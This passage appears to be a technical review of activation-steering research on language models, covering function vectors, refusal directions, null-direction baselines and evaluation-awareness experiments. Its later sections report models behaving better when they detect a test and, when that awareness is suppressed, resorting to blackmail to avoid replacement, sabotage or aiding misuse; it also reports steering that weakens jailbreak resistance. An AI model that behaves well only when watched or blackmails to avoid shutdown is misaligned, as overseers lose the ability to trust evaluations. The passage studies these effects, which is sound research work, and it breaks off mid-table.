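A function vector might work by recreating the activation the model would have had if the prompt had demonstrated the task correctly. Shih and colleagues tested this on two tasks, changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. A correct prompt contained ten examples, such as "dog" with "perro" and "cat" with "gato", followed by a new word. A shuffled prompt contained the same words but matched the answers to the wrong examples.

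The researchers then tried to restore the right answer on 64 shuffled prompts per model. They measured how much each edit raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. The table gives each gain as a fraction of the gain from copying the correct prompt's final-token activations into the chosen layer and every later one.

| Edit to the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
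| Correct prompt's activations, chosen layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
| Correct prompt's activation, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |

Natural size here means the distance between the correct and shuffled prompts' activations at the chosen layer. Its median was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The effective vectors had lengths of 210.80 in Qwen and 20.22 in Llama, about 77 and 26 times the median natural size. Inserting the real activation once achieved less than 2% of the reference gain, so the vectors can't have worked by recreating it at that layer.

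The failure at natural size adds little to this. If the effect of Qwen's vector were proportional to its length, shrinking it 77-fold would leave an effect of $0.544/77 \approx 0.007$, which is what the researchers measured.

The choice of layer also limits what the comparison can show. Shih and colleagues added the vectors after blocks 7 and 8, but the attention heads that supplied them are all in later layers. Copying the activation from block 7 can't restore what those heads have yet to compute, and they will still attend to the shuffled examples. The function vector may therefore supply early what the model would normally receive later, though in an unusually large amount, because the researchers multiplied the vectors by 15 in Qwen and by 10 in Llama.

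Another experiment fits this explanation. The researchers added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, around blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. The model had therefore not quickly converted the vector into a separate task state that could persist without it. But the result would be the same if the vector stayed in the residual stream until the layers that normally use the heads' output had used it.

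### When the labels change

If a function vector strengthens the model's grasp of a task, its effect should follow the right answer when the right answer gets a new label. Shih and colleagues assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, then to the other, and measured how steering changed the preference for label 0 over label 1. Let $g_0$ be the change when label 0 is correct and $g_1$ the change when label 1 is correct. Then

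$$S = \frac{g_0 - g_1}{2}, \qquad T = \frac{g_0 + g_1}{2}.$$

$S$ is positive if steering favours whichever label is correct, and $T$ measures any preference for a particular label regardless of its meaning.

The steering vectors did not act as a general signal for the correct answer. In Qwen, $S$ was −0.315 and $T$ was −1.094, so $g_0 = T + S = -1.409$ and $g_1 = T - S = -0.779$. Steering therefore pushed the model towards label 1 on average, whichever label was correct. In Llama, $S$ was −0.250 and $T$ was 0.225. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned labels in 93.3% of cases and Llama in 70.3%, so at least Qwen could clearly follow them.

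The vectors also do not seem to work only by promoting answer words directly. Adding them after the last block had almost no effect (−0.03 in Qwen and 0.06 in Llama, on the same scale as the table). Shih and colleagues place little weight on this experiment because another part of it narrowly missed a numerical tolerance. If this result is right, later layers must respond to the vectors, but that is not evidence that those layers use a stored value.

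These results come from one task and one layer per model, both chosen because steering worked well there. The effect was more specific in Llama, where other vectors of the same length did little, than in Qwen, where a vector for a different task worked at least as well as the right one. Some function vectors may write a usable task state even if these two don't.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

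Changing the question can also distinguish two edits that produce the same behaviour. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this for edits to a model's judgement that a request is harmful and edits to its tendency to refuse. They computed a harmfulness direction from activations at the end of the user's request, and a refusal direction from activations at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the request.

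The same requests grouped differently at the two positions. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activation at the end of the request tended to resemble those for other harmful requests, but its activation at the end of the prompt was closer to those for other accepted requests. Zhao and colleagues report that the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

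Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the refusal rate alone could not distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues then added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, the refusal direction changed the reply from "Certainly" to "No", which should not happen if the edit made the model judge the request more harmful.

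A reader of the forum post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that replying "No" to this question answers it, whereas a model that was really refusing would not answer. The researchers replied that the direction may just elicit words that models have learned to use when refusing. If so, even the label "refusal" may overstate what the direction represents.

The harmfulness direction can't have promoted one fixed reply, since it led to a refusal in one setting and "Certainly" in the other. This is good evidence that a model's judgement can be separated from its response. It does not establish that the direction represents harmfulness in particular, because we would expect a direction for danger or illegality to produce the same replies about cakes and bombs.

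### Steering as a change in the prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) offer a more favourable account of steering in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They propose that a model has degrees of belief in hidden concepts, such as the personality it should adopt. Examples in the prompt provide evidence for a concept, and steering changes the concept's prior probability, which is how likely the model considers it before seeing the evidence.

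In Bayes' theorem, the prior and the evidence add up when expressed as log-odds:

$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}.$$

Here $c$ is the concept, $c'$ is its absence and $x$ is the prompt. If the model represents the concept along a direction and its log-odds depend linearly on the position along that direction, steering with strength $m$ adds a constant $am$ whatever the prompt contains. Bigelow and colleagues also assume that each new example counts for less than the one before, which gives

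$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = am + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $b$ is the starting log-odds.

For example, if $a = 1$, $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the log-odds without steering reach zero when $\sqrt{N} = 4$, so the model needs 16 examples before the concept becomes more likely than not. Steering with $m = 2$ reduces this to 4 examples, and steering with $m = -2$ raises it to 36. A small change in steering can therefore cause a sudden change in behaviour if the number of examples is close to the threshold.

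Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation with five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism. Models were asked whether they would make a given statement, after seeing up to 128 questions answered as the persona would. The researchers fitted the four parameters to results at some steering strengths and predicted the results at others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98. Once the model had seen enough examples, its probabilities stayed near 1 for long stretches, which are easy to predict. But the equation also predicted the number of examples needed to reach the threshold, with a correlation of 0.97.

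This is strong evidence that steering has a simple and regular effect, and it counts against some crude explanations. The persona's answer was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half. A vector that only promoted "Yes" would have moved answers towards the persona's on one half and away from them on the other, so it could not have produced such a consistent shift.

### Whether a good prediction settles the content claim

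The equation describes belief in a concept, but the researchers measured the probability of an answer that matches the persona and assumed that the two were equal. The fit therefore supports the claim that steering shifts the log-odds of matching answers by a constant amount, but it does not show what the vector represents.

In the earlier example with two variables, steering changed the output by $2.4\alpha$, entirely through the nuisance variable. If that output is the log-odds of an answer, the Bayesian equation fits the effect of steering perfectly, with a slope of 2.4. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their steering vectors are not the true concept vectors, which is one reason they fit the slope instead of deriving it.

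The data also can't show that steering changes the prior in particular. A vector would add the same constant to the log-odds if it acted as one extra piece of evidence, worth the same amount in every prompt, or if it shifted the matching answer's log-odds after the model had finished weighing the evidence. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to measure the model's belief independently of the answers that belief is supposed to explain.

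The researchers fitted the equation to averages over 100 sets of examples, so it may not describe how a model responds to a single prompt. It also does not hold under strong steering, where the models' answers approach an even split between "Yes" and "No".

Steering a model towards one concept can also affect others in predictable ways. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to rate the emotions in short stories after each sentence. Steering for sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The researchers could partly predict these side effects from how close the emotions were on a map of the model's ratings (correlation 0.65). Such predictions are useful, but they are hardly evidence that the sadness vector represents only sadness.

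The persona experiments could provide stronger evidence by testing cases where rival descriptions of a vector predict different answers. A vector named after psychopathy might represent a general tendency to answer as an unpleasant character would. Adding it would still raise the rate of answers that match psychopathy, and that rate could follow the Bayesian equation just as closely. Researchers could apply the vector while the model judges statements that a psychopath would accept and a narcissist would reject, or the reverse. They could also give the model a new decision to make, as Shih and colleagues did by changing the next move, and check whether it chooses as someone with that personality would.

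## Which comparison a behavioural effect has to beat

A steering effect is the difference between a model's behaviour with steering and its behaviour under some other condition. The easiest comparison is with no steering, but a vector can produce an effect on that comparison merely by disturbing the model. Researchers therefore also steer with null directions, vectors that should not carry the target concept, and check whether the concept vector has a larger effect.

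| Comparison | Explanation that beating it rules out |
|---|---|
| No steering | The model would have behaved this way anyway |
| Random directions of equal length | Any edit of this size would have had the effect |
| Random directions within the main activation subspace | Any edit along the directions in which activations usually vary would have had it |
| Vectors rebuilt with scrambled labels | Any vector built by the same recipe from the same examples would have had it |

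### Why random directions are easy to beat

Disturbance alone can change behaviour a good deal. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model towards and away from social events in its narratives. A random direction lowered the score for social events by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and by 7.8 points at double that strength. Adding the probe's direction instead gave scores 24 and 34 points higher than the random direction did at the same strengths, so disturbance alone doesn't explain its effect. Even vectors built from unrelated sentences have changed how often a model resorts to blackmail in a safety test. These side effects vary from one vector to another, so a comparison needs more than one null direction.

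Using hundreds of random directions gives a better estimate of the disturbance, but it doesn't make the comparison much harder. Nearly all of them are almost at right angles to the vector being tested. To see why, let $v$ be a steering vector of length one in $d$ dimensions, and let $u$ be a random direction of length one. If we rotate the coordinates so that $v$ lies along the first axis, the cosine between the two vectors is just $u_1$, the first coordinate of $u$. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages $1/d$. The typical cosine is therefore

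$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}.$$

Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) derived the distribution of angles between random directions in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*. In Qwen3-14B, an open model whose activations have 5,120 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a typical magnitude of 0.014.

The same calculation applies to the gradient of the behaviour, the direction in which a small edit has the most effect. A vector with a cosine of only 0.15 to the gradient would have about 11 times the effect of a typical random direction of the same length. It could therefore easily beat a random baseline even though it is mostly orthogonal to the gradient.

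Less arbitrary comparisons can reverse the conclusion. In Qwen2.5-7B, the function vector that Shih and colleagues tested had about three times the effect of a random direction of equal length, but a smaller effect than three other vectors of that length, including one for a different task.

### Directions in which activations vary

Real activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along most others. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) generated artificial activations with the same averages and correlations as real ones, then used the difference between two of them as a baseline direction. At equal length, these differences changed GPT-2's predictions more than ordinary random directions did.

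Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction changed the model's predictions far more than a random shift of the same size, which made the reconstruction errors seem pathological. In the better comparison, with the new null directions, the errors generally looked normal, although the result varied by layer.

A simpler way to get such null directions is to randomly combine the few directions along which activations vary most. These combinations are harder to beat, partly because a steering vector may lie mostly in the same small subspace.

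### Matching side effects in place of length

Two edits of equal length can disturb a model very differently, so equal length does not guarantee a fair comparison. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, instead chose each vector's strength so that all vectors had the same side effect on unrelated text, much as Sadeghi and Becker did when comparing probing and steering directions. They measured the side effect by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

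$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of word $i$ before and after steering. It is zero if steering changes nothing. For a model evenly split between two words, a shift to 71% and 29% gives a KL of about 0.1, which is roughly the average that Luo and colleagues allowed.

Let $\kappa$ be the KL on unrelated text, $c$ the strength of the edit and $s$ the behaviour score. For small edits,

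$$\kappa \approx \tfrac12 c^2\, v^\top F v, \qquad \Delta s \approx c\, v^\top \nabla s = \sqrt{2\kappa}\;\frac{v^\top \nabla s}{\sqrt{v^\top F v}}.$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to a small change in each direction. For an edit $v$ made just before the output matrix, $v^\top F v$ is the variance of the changes in the words' logits, with each word weighted by its original probability (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*). Raising every logit by the same amount gives a variance of zero, and it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

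The last fraction is then the gain in behaviour per unit of disturbance. Suppose vectors $a$ and $b$ both have length one, and adding $a$ raises the behaviour score by 1 and adding $b$ raises it by 2. If $v^\top F v$ is 1 for $a$ and 16 for $b$, matching the KL means adding $b$ at a quarter of the strength of $a$, so $b$ has half the effect of $a$ rather than twice the effect.

Matching by KL on unrelated text can miss large changes to words that the model rarely uses there. Raising the logit of a word with probability 0.001 by 3 makes its odds 20 times as high, but adds only about 0.016 to the KL. A vector that promotes an answer word could therefore have little effect on the KL and still largely determine the result of a test in which that word is an option. The choice of measure also matters. For example, *FishBack* (2026) counts only changes among words other than the concept's own.

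### The SteerCheck audit

Luo and colleagues used this method to test a difference-of-means vector meant to make Qwen3-14B stick to the truth when a user is wrong. They added it at layer 28 on 128 questions with two possible answers and measured the logit of the desired answer relative to the other. The vector raised this score by 4.23 on average.

They then made 960 further edits with null directions, 320 of each kind, all matched to a KL between 0.09 and 0.11. To scramble the labels, they flipped a coin for each pair of examples to decide which one counted as positive.

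| Null directions | 95th percentile of effects | Directions that beat 4.23 | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 to the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random within the eight main activation directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Scrambled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The random directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the real vector's effect. If the effects were linear, this average would be near zero, since a random direction and its reverse are equally likely. So disturbing the model must have favoured the desired answers in some general way, and a comparison with no steering would have included that part in the vector's effect. However, subtracting the vector lowered the score by 3.90, which general disturbance can't explain.

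The cosines between the steering vector and the directions drawn from the main subspace had a standard deviation of 0.34. We would expect $1/\sqrt 8 \approx 0.35$ for a vector lying entirely within this eight-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional space. So the steering vector lay almost entirely within the subspace, and it still beat all 320 directions drawn from it.

The vector narrowly failed the comparison with vectors made from scrambled labels. It exceeded their 95th percentile, but Luo and colleagues had set a significance level of 0.01 in advance. Four of the 320 scrambled vectors did at least as well as the real one, which gives $p = 5/321 \approx 0.016$ when the real vector is counted too. It would have passed if two had done so instead of four.

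Luo and colleagues' complete test also required the effect to hold on the questions where steering worked worst. The vector failed this part against all three kinds of null direction, because it lowered the score by 1.5 or more on at least seven of the 128 questions. They don't know how often a good vector would pass this part, so they treat the failure as a lack of proof, not as evidence that the vector has no specific effect.

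### Scrambled vectors that keep the concept

One might expect scrambling to remove the concept, but it often leaves a large amount behind. Suppose the difference between the activations in pair $i$ is $d_i = m + e_i$, where $m$ is common to all pairs and $e_i$ is peculiar to that pair. With $n$ pairs and random signs $\epsilon_i = \pm 1$, the scrambled vector is

$$\frac1n \sum_i \epsilon_i d_i = \Big(\frac1n \sum_i \epsilon_i\Big)\, m + \frac1n \sum_i \epsilon_i e_i.$$

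The signs rarely cancel exactly, and their average is typically about $1/\sqrt n$. If the individual parts are unrelated to one another, their sum also shrinks to about $1/\sqrt n$ of the length of a single one. Both parts shrink at the same rate, so once the researcher scales the vector back up, it contains $m$ in about the same proportion as a single pair does. If the individual parts are also at right angles to $m$ and have length $\lVert e \rVert$, the typical cosine with the real vector is

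$$A = \frac{\lVert m \rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert m \rVert^2 + \lVert e \rVert^2}}.$$

Using more pairs doesn't reduce it. In the extreme case where all pairs have the same difference, every scrambled vector is a copy of the original or its exact reverse.

For the audited vector, the general form of this formula gave a standard deviation of 0.61 for the cosines, and the measured value was 0.58. Across 21 combinations of model, layer and dataset, simulated values ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. These came from two related families of Qwen models, so the overlap may be smaller elsewhere.

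The comparison with scrambled labels is still a valid test of whether the labels matter, provided the two members of each pair would be interchangeable without them. If the labels made no difference, the real vector would be just one more vector with randomly assigned signs. Its chance of ranking among the top five of 321 would be 5 in 321, however similar the vectors were to one another.

The overlap limits what can be concluded when the real vector fails to beat the scrambled ones. The four scrambled vectors that beat it had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so they were close to copies. Their success is very weak evidence that a vector without the concept would have worked as well.

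Directions with much less overlap also had large effects. Among all 960 directions, those with cosines around 0.30 achieved 73% of the real vector's effect on average, and those around 0.49 achieved 85%. Matching by KL may partly explain this. If a direction were 0.3 times the real vector plus a remainder that affects nothing, matching its KL to the real vector's would scale it up until the real vector's component was back at full strength, which would produce the full effect. But the three kinds of null direction differ in more than their cosines, and this pattern comes from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

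A failure would also mean little if no vector could pass the test. Luo and colleagues therefore ran positive controls with 512 questions and 999 null directions of each kind. A vector for continuing English text in French passed the complete test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for less toxic text passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of these three passes held when the analysis allowed slight departures from the assumption about interchangeable pairs.

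### A more favourable verdict

Raj (2026, *How Far Can You Steer?*) tested the same type of vector and concluded that its effects were specific to the learned direction. Raj studied seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, Raj looked for the edit that had the largest effect while keeping the loss of accuracy on three standard benchmarks within a set limit. Raj called the resulting trade-off a behaviour–capability frontier.

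The effects on behaviour held up well on new data, but the edits often exceeded the limits on accuracy loss. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the selected edits passed on both behaviour and accuracy. This rose to 72.7% with a limit of three points and 76.8% with a limit of five.

Raj then compared the 109 distinct edits with 20 null directions of each kind. The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while the length-matched, KL-matched and label-shuffled vectors all averaged below 0.004. This looks much more decisive than Luo and colleagues' result.

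The average effect of shuffled vectors is easy to beat, though, because about half of them point towards the concept and half away from it, so their effects cancel to near zero even when many are large. The results for individual edits are more informative. Raj checked how often the real vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the null effects, which with 20 values lies between the largest and the second largest. It did so for 79 of the 109 edits against shuffled vectors, 105 against random directions matched by length and 92 against random directions matched by KL, so matching by KL made random directions harder to beat.

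The vector that failed in SteerCheck would probably have passed by this standard. If Luo and colleagues had drawn only 20 of their 320 scrambled vectors, they would have had a 77% chance of missing all four that beat the real vector. Raj's vectors passed against shuffled labels in 72% of cases, so the two sets of results are fairly similar. The verdicts differ mainly because Raj relied on averages, while Luo and colleagues counted individual scrambled vectors and set a strict threshold. With 20 null directions, the smallest possible p-value is $1/21 \approx 0.048$, so Raj treats the percentiles as descriptive. Raj also matched the shuffled vectors by length rather than KL, which may have made them easier or harder to beat.

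Raj's tests of free-form writing show why it is also worth subtracting a vector. A language model rated hallucination, meaning invented or unsupported claims, from 0 to 4. Adding the hallucination vector raised the average rating from 1.86 to about 2.08, but subtracting it, which should have lowered the rating, raised it by about as much. Sycophancy ratings followed the expected order, with averages of 1.35 with subtraction, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with addition.

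### General, control and robust specificity

Null directions test whether other vectors would have had the same effect. Researchers can also ask whether the vector changed other behaviours. Goyal and Daumé divide this question into three:

- General specificity: the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity: the model keeps behaviours closely related to the target.
- Robust specificity: the model keeps those related behaviours when the inputs change, for example under attack.

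In one experiment, Goyal and Daumé used steering to reduce needless refusals, such as refusing to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, without making the model help with real weapons. They tested robustness with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The table gives results before and after steering with a difference-of-means vector. The vector's positive examples included refusals of harmful requests, to help preserve those refusals. The safety scores come from a classifier that detects harmful text, and 1 is the safest.

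| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety on harmful requests | Safety with a jailbreak added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Four other steering methods had the same weakness. Goyal and Daumé also found this pattern when they steered models to follow a supplied text that contradicted what the models had learned in training. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference-of-means vector raised accuracy on questions with a contradicting text from 0.35 to 0.52 and barely changed accuracy on questions without a text (0.49 to 0.48), but it lowered accuracy from 0.46 to 0.25 when the text was irrelevant.

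The loss of safety under jailbreaks is a serious defect for a developer whatever causes it, but it is less clear what we can infer from it about the vector's content. Goyal and Daumé found that harmful requests with jailbreaks produce activations close to those of harmless requests. If the model already represents these requests as harmless, even a vector that encoded only needless refusal would make it answer more of them. The vector might instead encode a general tendency to comply, which has a visible effect only where the model is undecided. Goyal and Daumé compared steered models only with unsteered ones, so some of the loss could also come from disturbance that a random vector would cause.

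### What a perfect pass leaves undecided

If a vector beats every null direction at equal KL, has the opposite effect when reversed, and leaves related behaviours unchanged even under attack, a different vector might still do equally well. According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), one dimension is enough to control refusals that come from safety training, but several distinct directions give comparable control.

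*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes a more general argument. If adding $v_0$ has no effect on the output, then for small edits $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect, so behaviour can't show which of them the model uses. The argument is sound for any prompt where such a $v_0$ exists, but the paper's experiments support it less well. In Qwen2.5-3B, adding a vector of the same length at right angles to the steering vector moved the logits 85% to 105% as far as steering had. In Llama-3.1-8B, two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 had similar effects on a classifier's ratings, which could also mean that neither had much effect.

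An inert component also wouldn't change which concept was responsible for the effect. A more serious problem for the content claim is that other properties go with the label. Scrambling the labels breaks the vector's link with both the target concept and every such nuisance. If the real vector beats the scrambled ones, something that differs consistently between the two sets of examples matters, but it could be a nuisance. In the example with $t$ and $n$, the difference-of-means vector would beat scrambled vectors that contain less of $n$, even though $t$ has no effect.

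This is why Xu and Sun compared their Kantian vector with a utilitarian one, which also includes the effect of being asked for a theory. Yuan and Vlachos suggest other remedies for a vector that may favour an answer label, such as balancing the labels among the successes and failures used to build it, or removing the part of it that directly promotes the answer words.

The data in SteerCheck may have a nuisance of this sort. In the examples that Luo and colleagues used to build a vector, the desired answer always began with "No" and the other with "Yes". The vector could therefore represent truth, disagreement with the user or a preference for "No", and all three would predict a higher score when the user is wrong.

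To separate truth from disagreement, Luo and colleagues wrote two matching sets of prompts about 64 facts, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored each model in two ways. All four scores improved when the user was wrong, but three fell when the user was right, as one would expect from a vector for disagreeing with the user. Humans also rated the models' written answers. By these ratings, steering raised DeepSeek's rate of correct facts by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong, without lowering it when the user was right. Steering made almost no difference to Qwen's written answers.

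## Evaluation awareness as a test case

Developers test language models for harmful behaviour before release to predict how the models will behave afterwards. Some models can tell a test from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well partly because it detects a test, the results will be too favourable. Developers have therefore repeated tests while trying to suppress the model's representation of being tested, and measured how much more often it misbehaves.

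How often a model mentions a test is a poor measure of how often it recognises one, although mentions would be simpler to count. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. When the institute asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

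Suppose a model suspects a test in a share $q$ of trials. If it misbehaves at rate $a$ in those trials and at rate $b$ in the others, the measured rate is

$$R = qa + (1-q)b.$$

The developers want to know $b$. Ideally, steering would reduce $q$ to zero and leave $b$ unchanged. If it only reduces $q$ to 0.8, and $a$ is zero, a measured rate of 2% means $b$ is $0.02/0.2 = 10\%$. Leftover suspicion makes the measured rate too low as an estimate of $b$. If the vector also weakens the model's safety behaviour, $b$ itself rises and the estimate may be too high. Both errors can occur at once, so the measured rate is neither an upper nor a lower limit on $b$ unless the researchers know what else the vector changed.

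### Claude Sonnet 4.5

In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), a safety report published with the model, Anthropic describes steering with 14 vectors. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four was the difference between the model's activations on a pair of prompts. One pair contrasted an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with an AI simply having a conversation. The researchers subtracted each vector at every token.

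The main test used 100 honeypots, invented situations in which the model could benefit from doing something unethical, such as deleting evidence. Without steering, the model mentioned a test in over 80% of its responses and never misbehaved. All 14 vectors reduced these mentions. Some also caused misbehaviour, at rates of up to 8–9%, but for most vectors the rate was either zero or between 1% and 5%. Ten random autoencoder features, scaled to the same length as the evaluation features, reduced mentions by less and caused no misbehaviour.

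This is good evidence that disturbance of that size doesn't generally cause misbehaviour. The evidence about any single vector is weaker. Each prompt accounts for one percentage point, and a feature no different from the ten random ones would have a 1 in 11 chance of having the largest effect of the eleven. Anthropic also chose the steering strengths to make the effects as visible as possible without badly degrading the output. The random features were not a matched control for the four prompt-based vectors, which varied in length.

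The effect of steering depended on the evaluation. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, the model always mentioned a test, and steering raised misbehaviour from zero to one or a few cases. On an evaluation about financial crimes, the model mentioned a test only 10% of the time and never misbehaved, with or without steering. An earlier version of the model was much more sensitive to the same steering vectors.

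Anthropic acknowledges that its vectors might combine evaluation awareness with a tendency to behave ethically. It considers this less likely because the prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour and the features don't seem to encode it. However, a vector can encode a property that its prompts never mention. A feature for suspicious content might also help a model detect real fraud, and suppressing it would then make the model less careful outside tests too.

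The researchers also tested whether the features play a role in unsteered behaviour. They took 1,000 responses from the earlier version and set aside those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the evaluation features did slightly better than chance at predicting which responses were misaligned, even when measured only on the prompt. This suggests that the features play some part in ordinary responses, but they explained little of the variation. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness. It adds that this need not involve strategic deception, because recognising a test might remind the model of its principles.

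### Claude Opus 4.6

For Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic changed both the vectors and the controls. It used four vectors, all derived from contrasting prompts, and applied them at every layer. It now made the controls the same way as the evaluation vectors, but from pairs of sentences with similar structure and no connection to safety, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

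In automated audits, where another model invents situations and plays the user, steering with the testing-versus-conversation vector reduced mentions of a test and moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with human misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. The other evaluation vectors and the controls had much smaller effects on both measures. Steering did not significantly change accuracy on two sets of biology questions, which is evidence against a general loss of ability.

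Rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime stayed near zero whichever steering vector the researchers used, although mentions of a test sometimes fell substantially. These low rates would be reassuring if the model had stopped suspecting a test. To check whether it had, Anthropic used an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. It applied the oracle to 50 random tokens from each response in the blackmail test and counted the response as aware if any description suggested awareness of a test. Steering considerably reduced the share of aware responses, but the share remained fairly high.

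If 80% of responses were still aware, the near-zero blackmail rate would be much weaker evidence about $b$. Finding no blackmail in 100 trials would normally rule out a rate above about 3%, but with $q = 0.8$ and $a = 0$, it would only rule out values of $b$ above about 15%.

The oracle may also overestimate the remaining awareness. If it wrongly reported a test at 2% of tokens, and its errors were independent, $1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$ of responses would have at least one false report in 50 tokens and so count as aware, even if none were.

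Anthropic offers two interpretations of the audit results. The model may be more likely to help with misuse in practice than the tests suggest. Alternatively, checking whether a situation is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, including with real users. If so, steering removes a safeguard that would normally remain in place, and the steered rate overstates the risk.

### A vector about bookshelves

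The Security Institute's Model Transparency Team tried to replicate these experiments on GLM-5, an open-weight model. Smith describes the results in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news article based on the team's post. The team used a blackmail scenario from the same set of tests, in which a model working for a company can use a compromising secret to avoid being replaced. They steered at all layers and monitored GLM-5's performance on mathematics and using software tools to check that steering had not badly damaged the model.

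One control vector was built from two sentences about a woman placing a book on a shelf, the bottom shelf in one and the top shelf in the other. Its effect on blackmail was about as large as that of one built from evaluation and deployment prompts. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to frequent mentions of a test and no blackmail. Smith does not give the blackmail rates, so it is hard to judge how close the two vectors' effects were.

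The opposite effects in the two directions are evidence against general damage, but they also show that an unrelated vector can push towards or away from blackmail. About half of such vectors should therefore push towards it by chance. If effects as large as the bookshelf vector's are common, a similar effect from an evaluation vector, even in the predicted direction, is only weak evidence that its label is correct.

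However, the bookshelf vector also changed how often the model mentioned a test. It may have contained some evaluation awareness, since the difference between two sentences includes much besides the intended contrast. In that case the vector was a bad control, but its effect would support the idea that suspecting a test suppresses blackmail. Alternatively, both vectors may have changed some other property that separately affects blackmail and mentions of a test.

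Stronger steering did not always produce larger effects. A vector could also make the model mention a test less often while reducing misbehaviour in the responses that didn't mention one. If the vector had simply suppressed awareness, misbehaviour in those responses should have increased.

The team still thought that Anthropic's experiments were probably detecting real evaluation gaming, meaning that models behave better because they recognise a test. They wanted more work, particularly on the effects of unrelated vectors, before anyone relied on the results. Their view is reasonable, since they had separately found signs of evaluation gaming in GLM-5, but the steering results add little support for it as long as unrelated vectors can match them.

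The Opus 4.6 controls do not show whether the problem is specific to GLM-5. They had small effects in the audits, but no vector caused much blackmail in Opus 4.6, so the blackmail scenario could not reveal the same problem.

### Five routes to misbehaviour

A vector meant to suppress evaluation awareness could increase misbehaviour in at least five ways. The model might believe less strongly that it is in a test, or mention tests less without changing its belief. It might still suspect a test but change its view of what the test is for. The vector might weaken safety behaviour directly, or just disturb the model's reasoning. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

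| What the vector changes | Misbehaviour where the model never mentions a test, steered or not | Misbehaviour where the model already thinks the situation is real | Answer when asked whether this is a test, and of what | Misbehaviour with the vector reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a test | Rises | No change | "No" more often | Falls |
| Talk of a test | No change | No change | Possibly "no", despite the belief | Falls |
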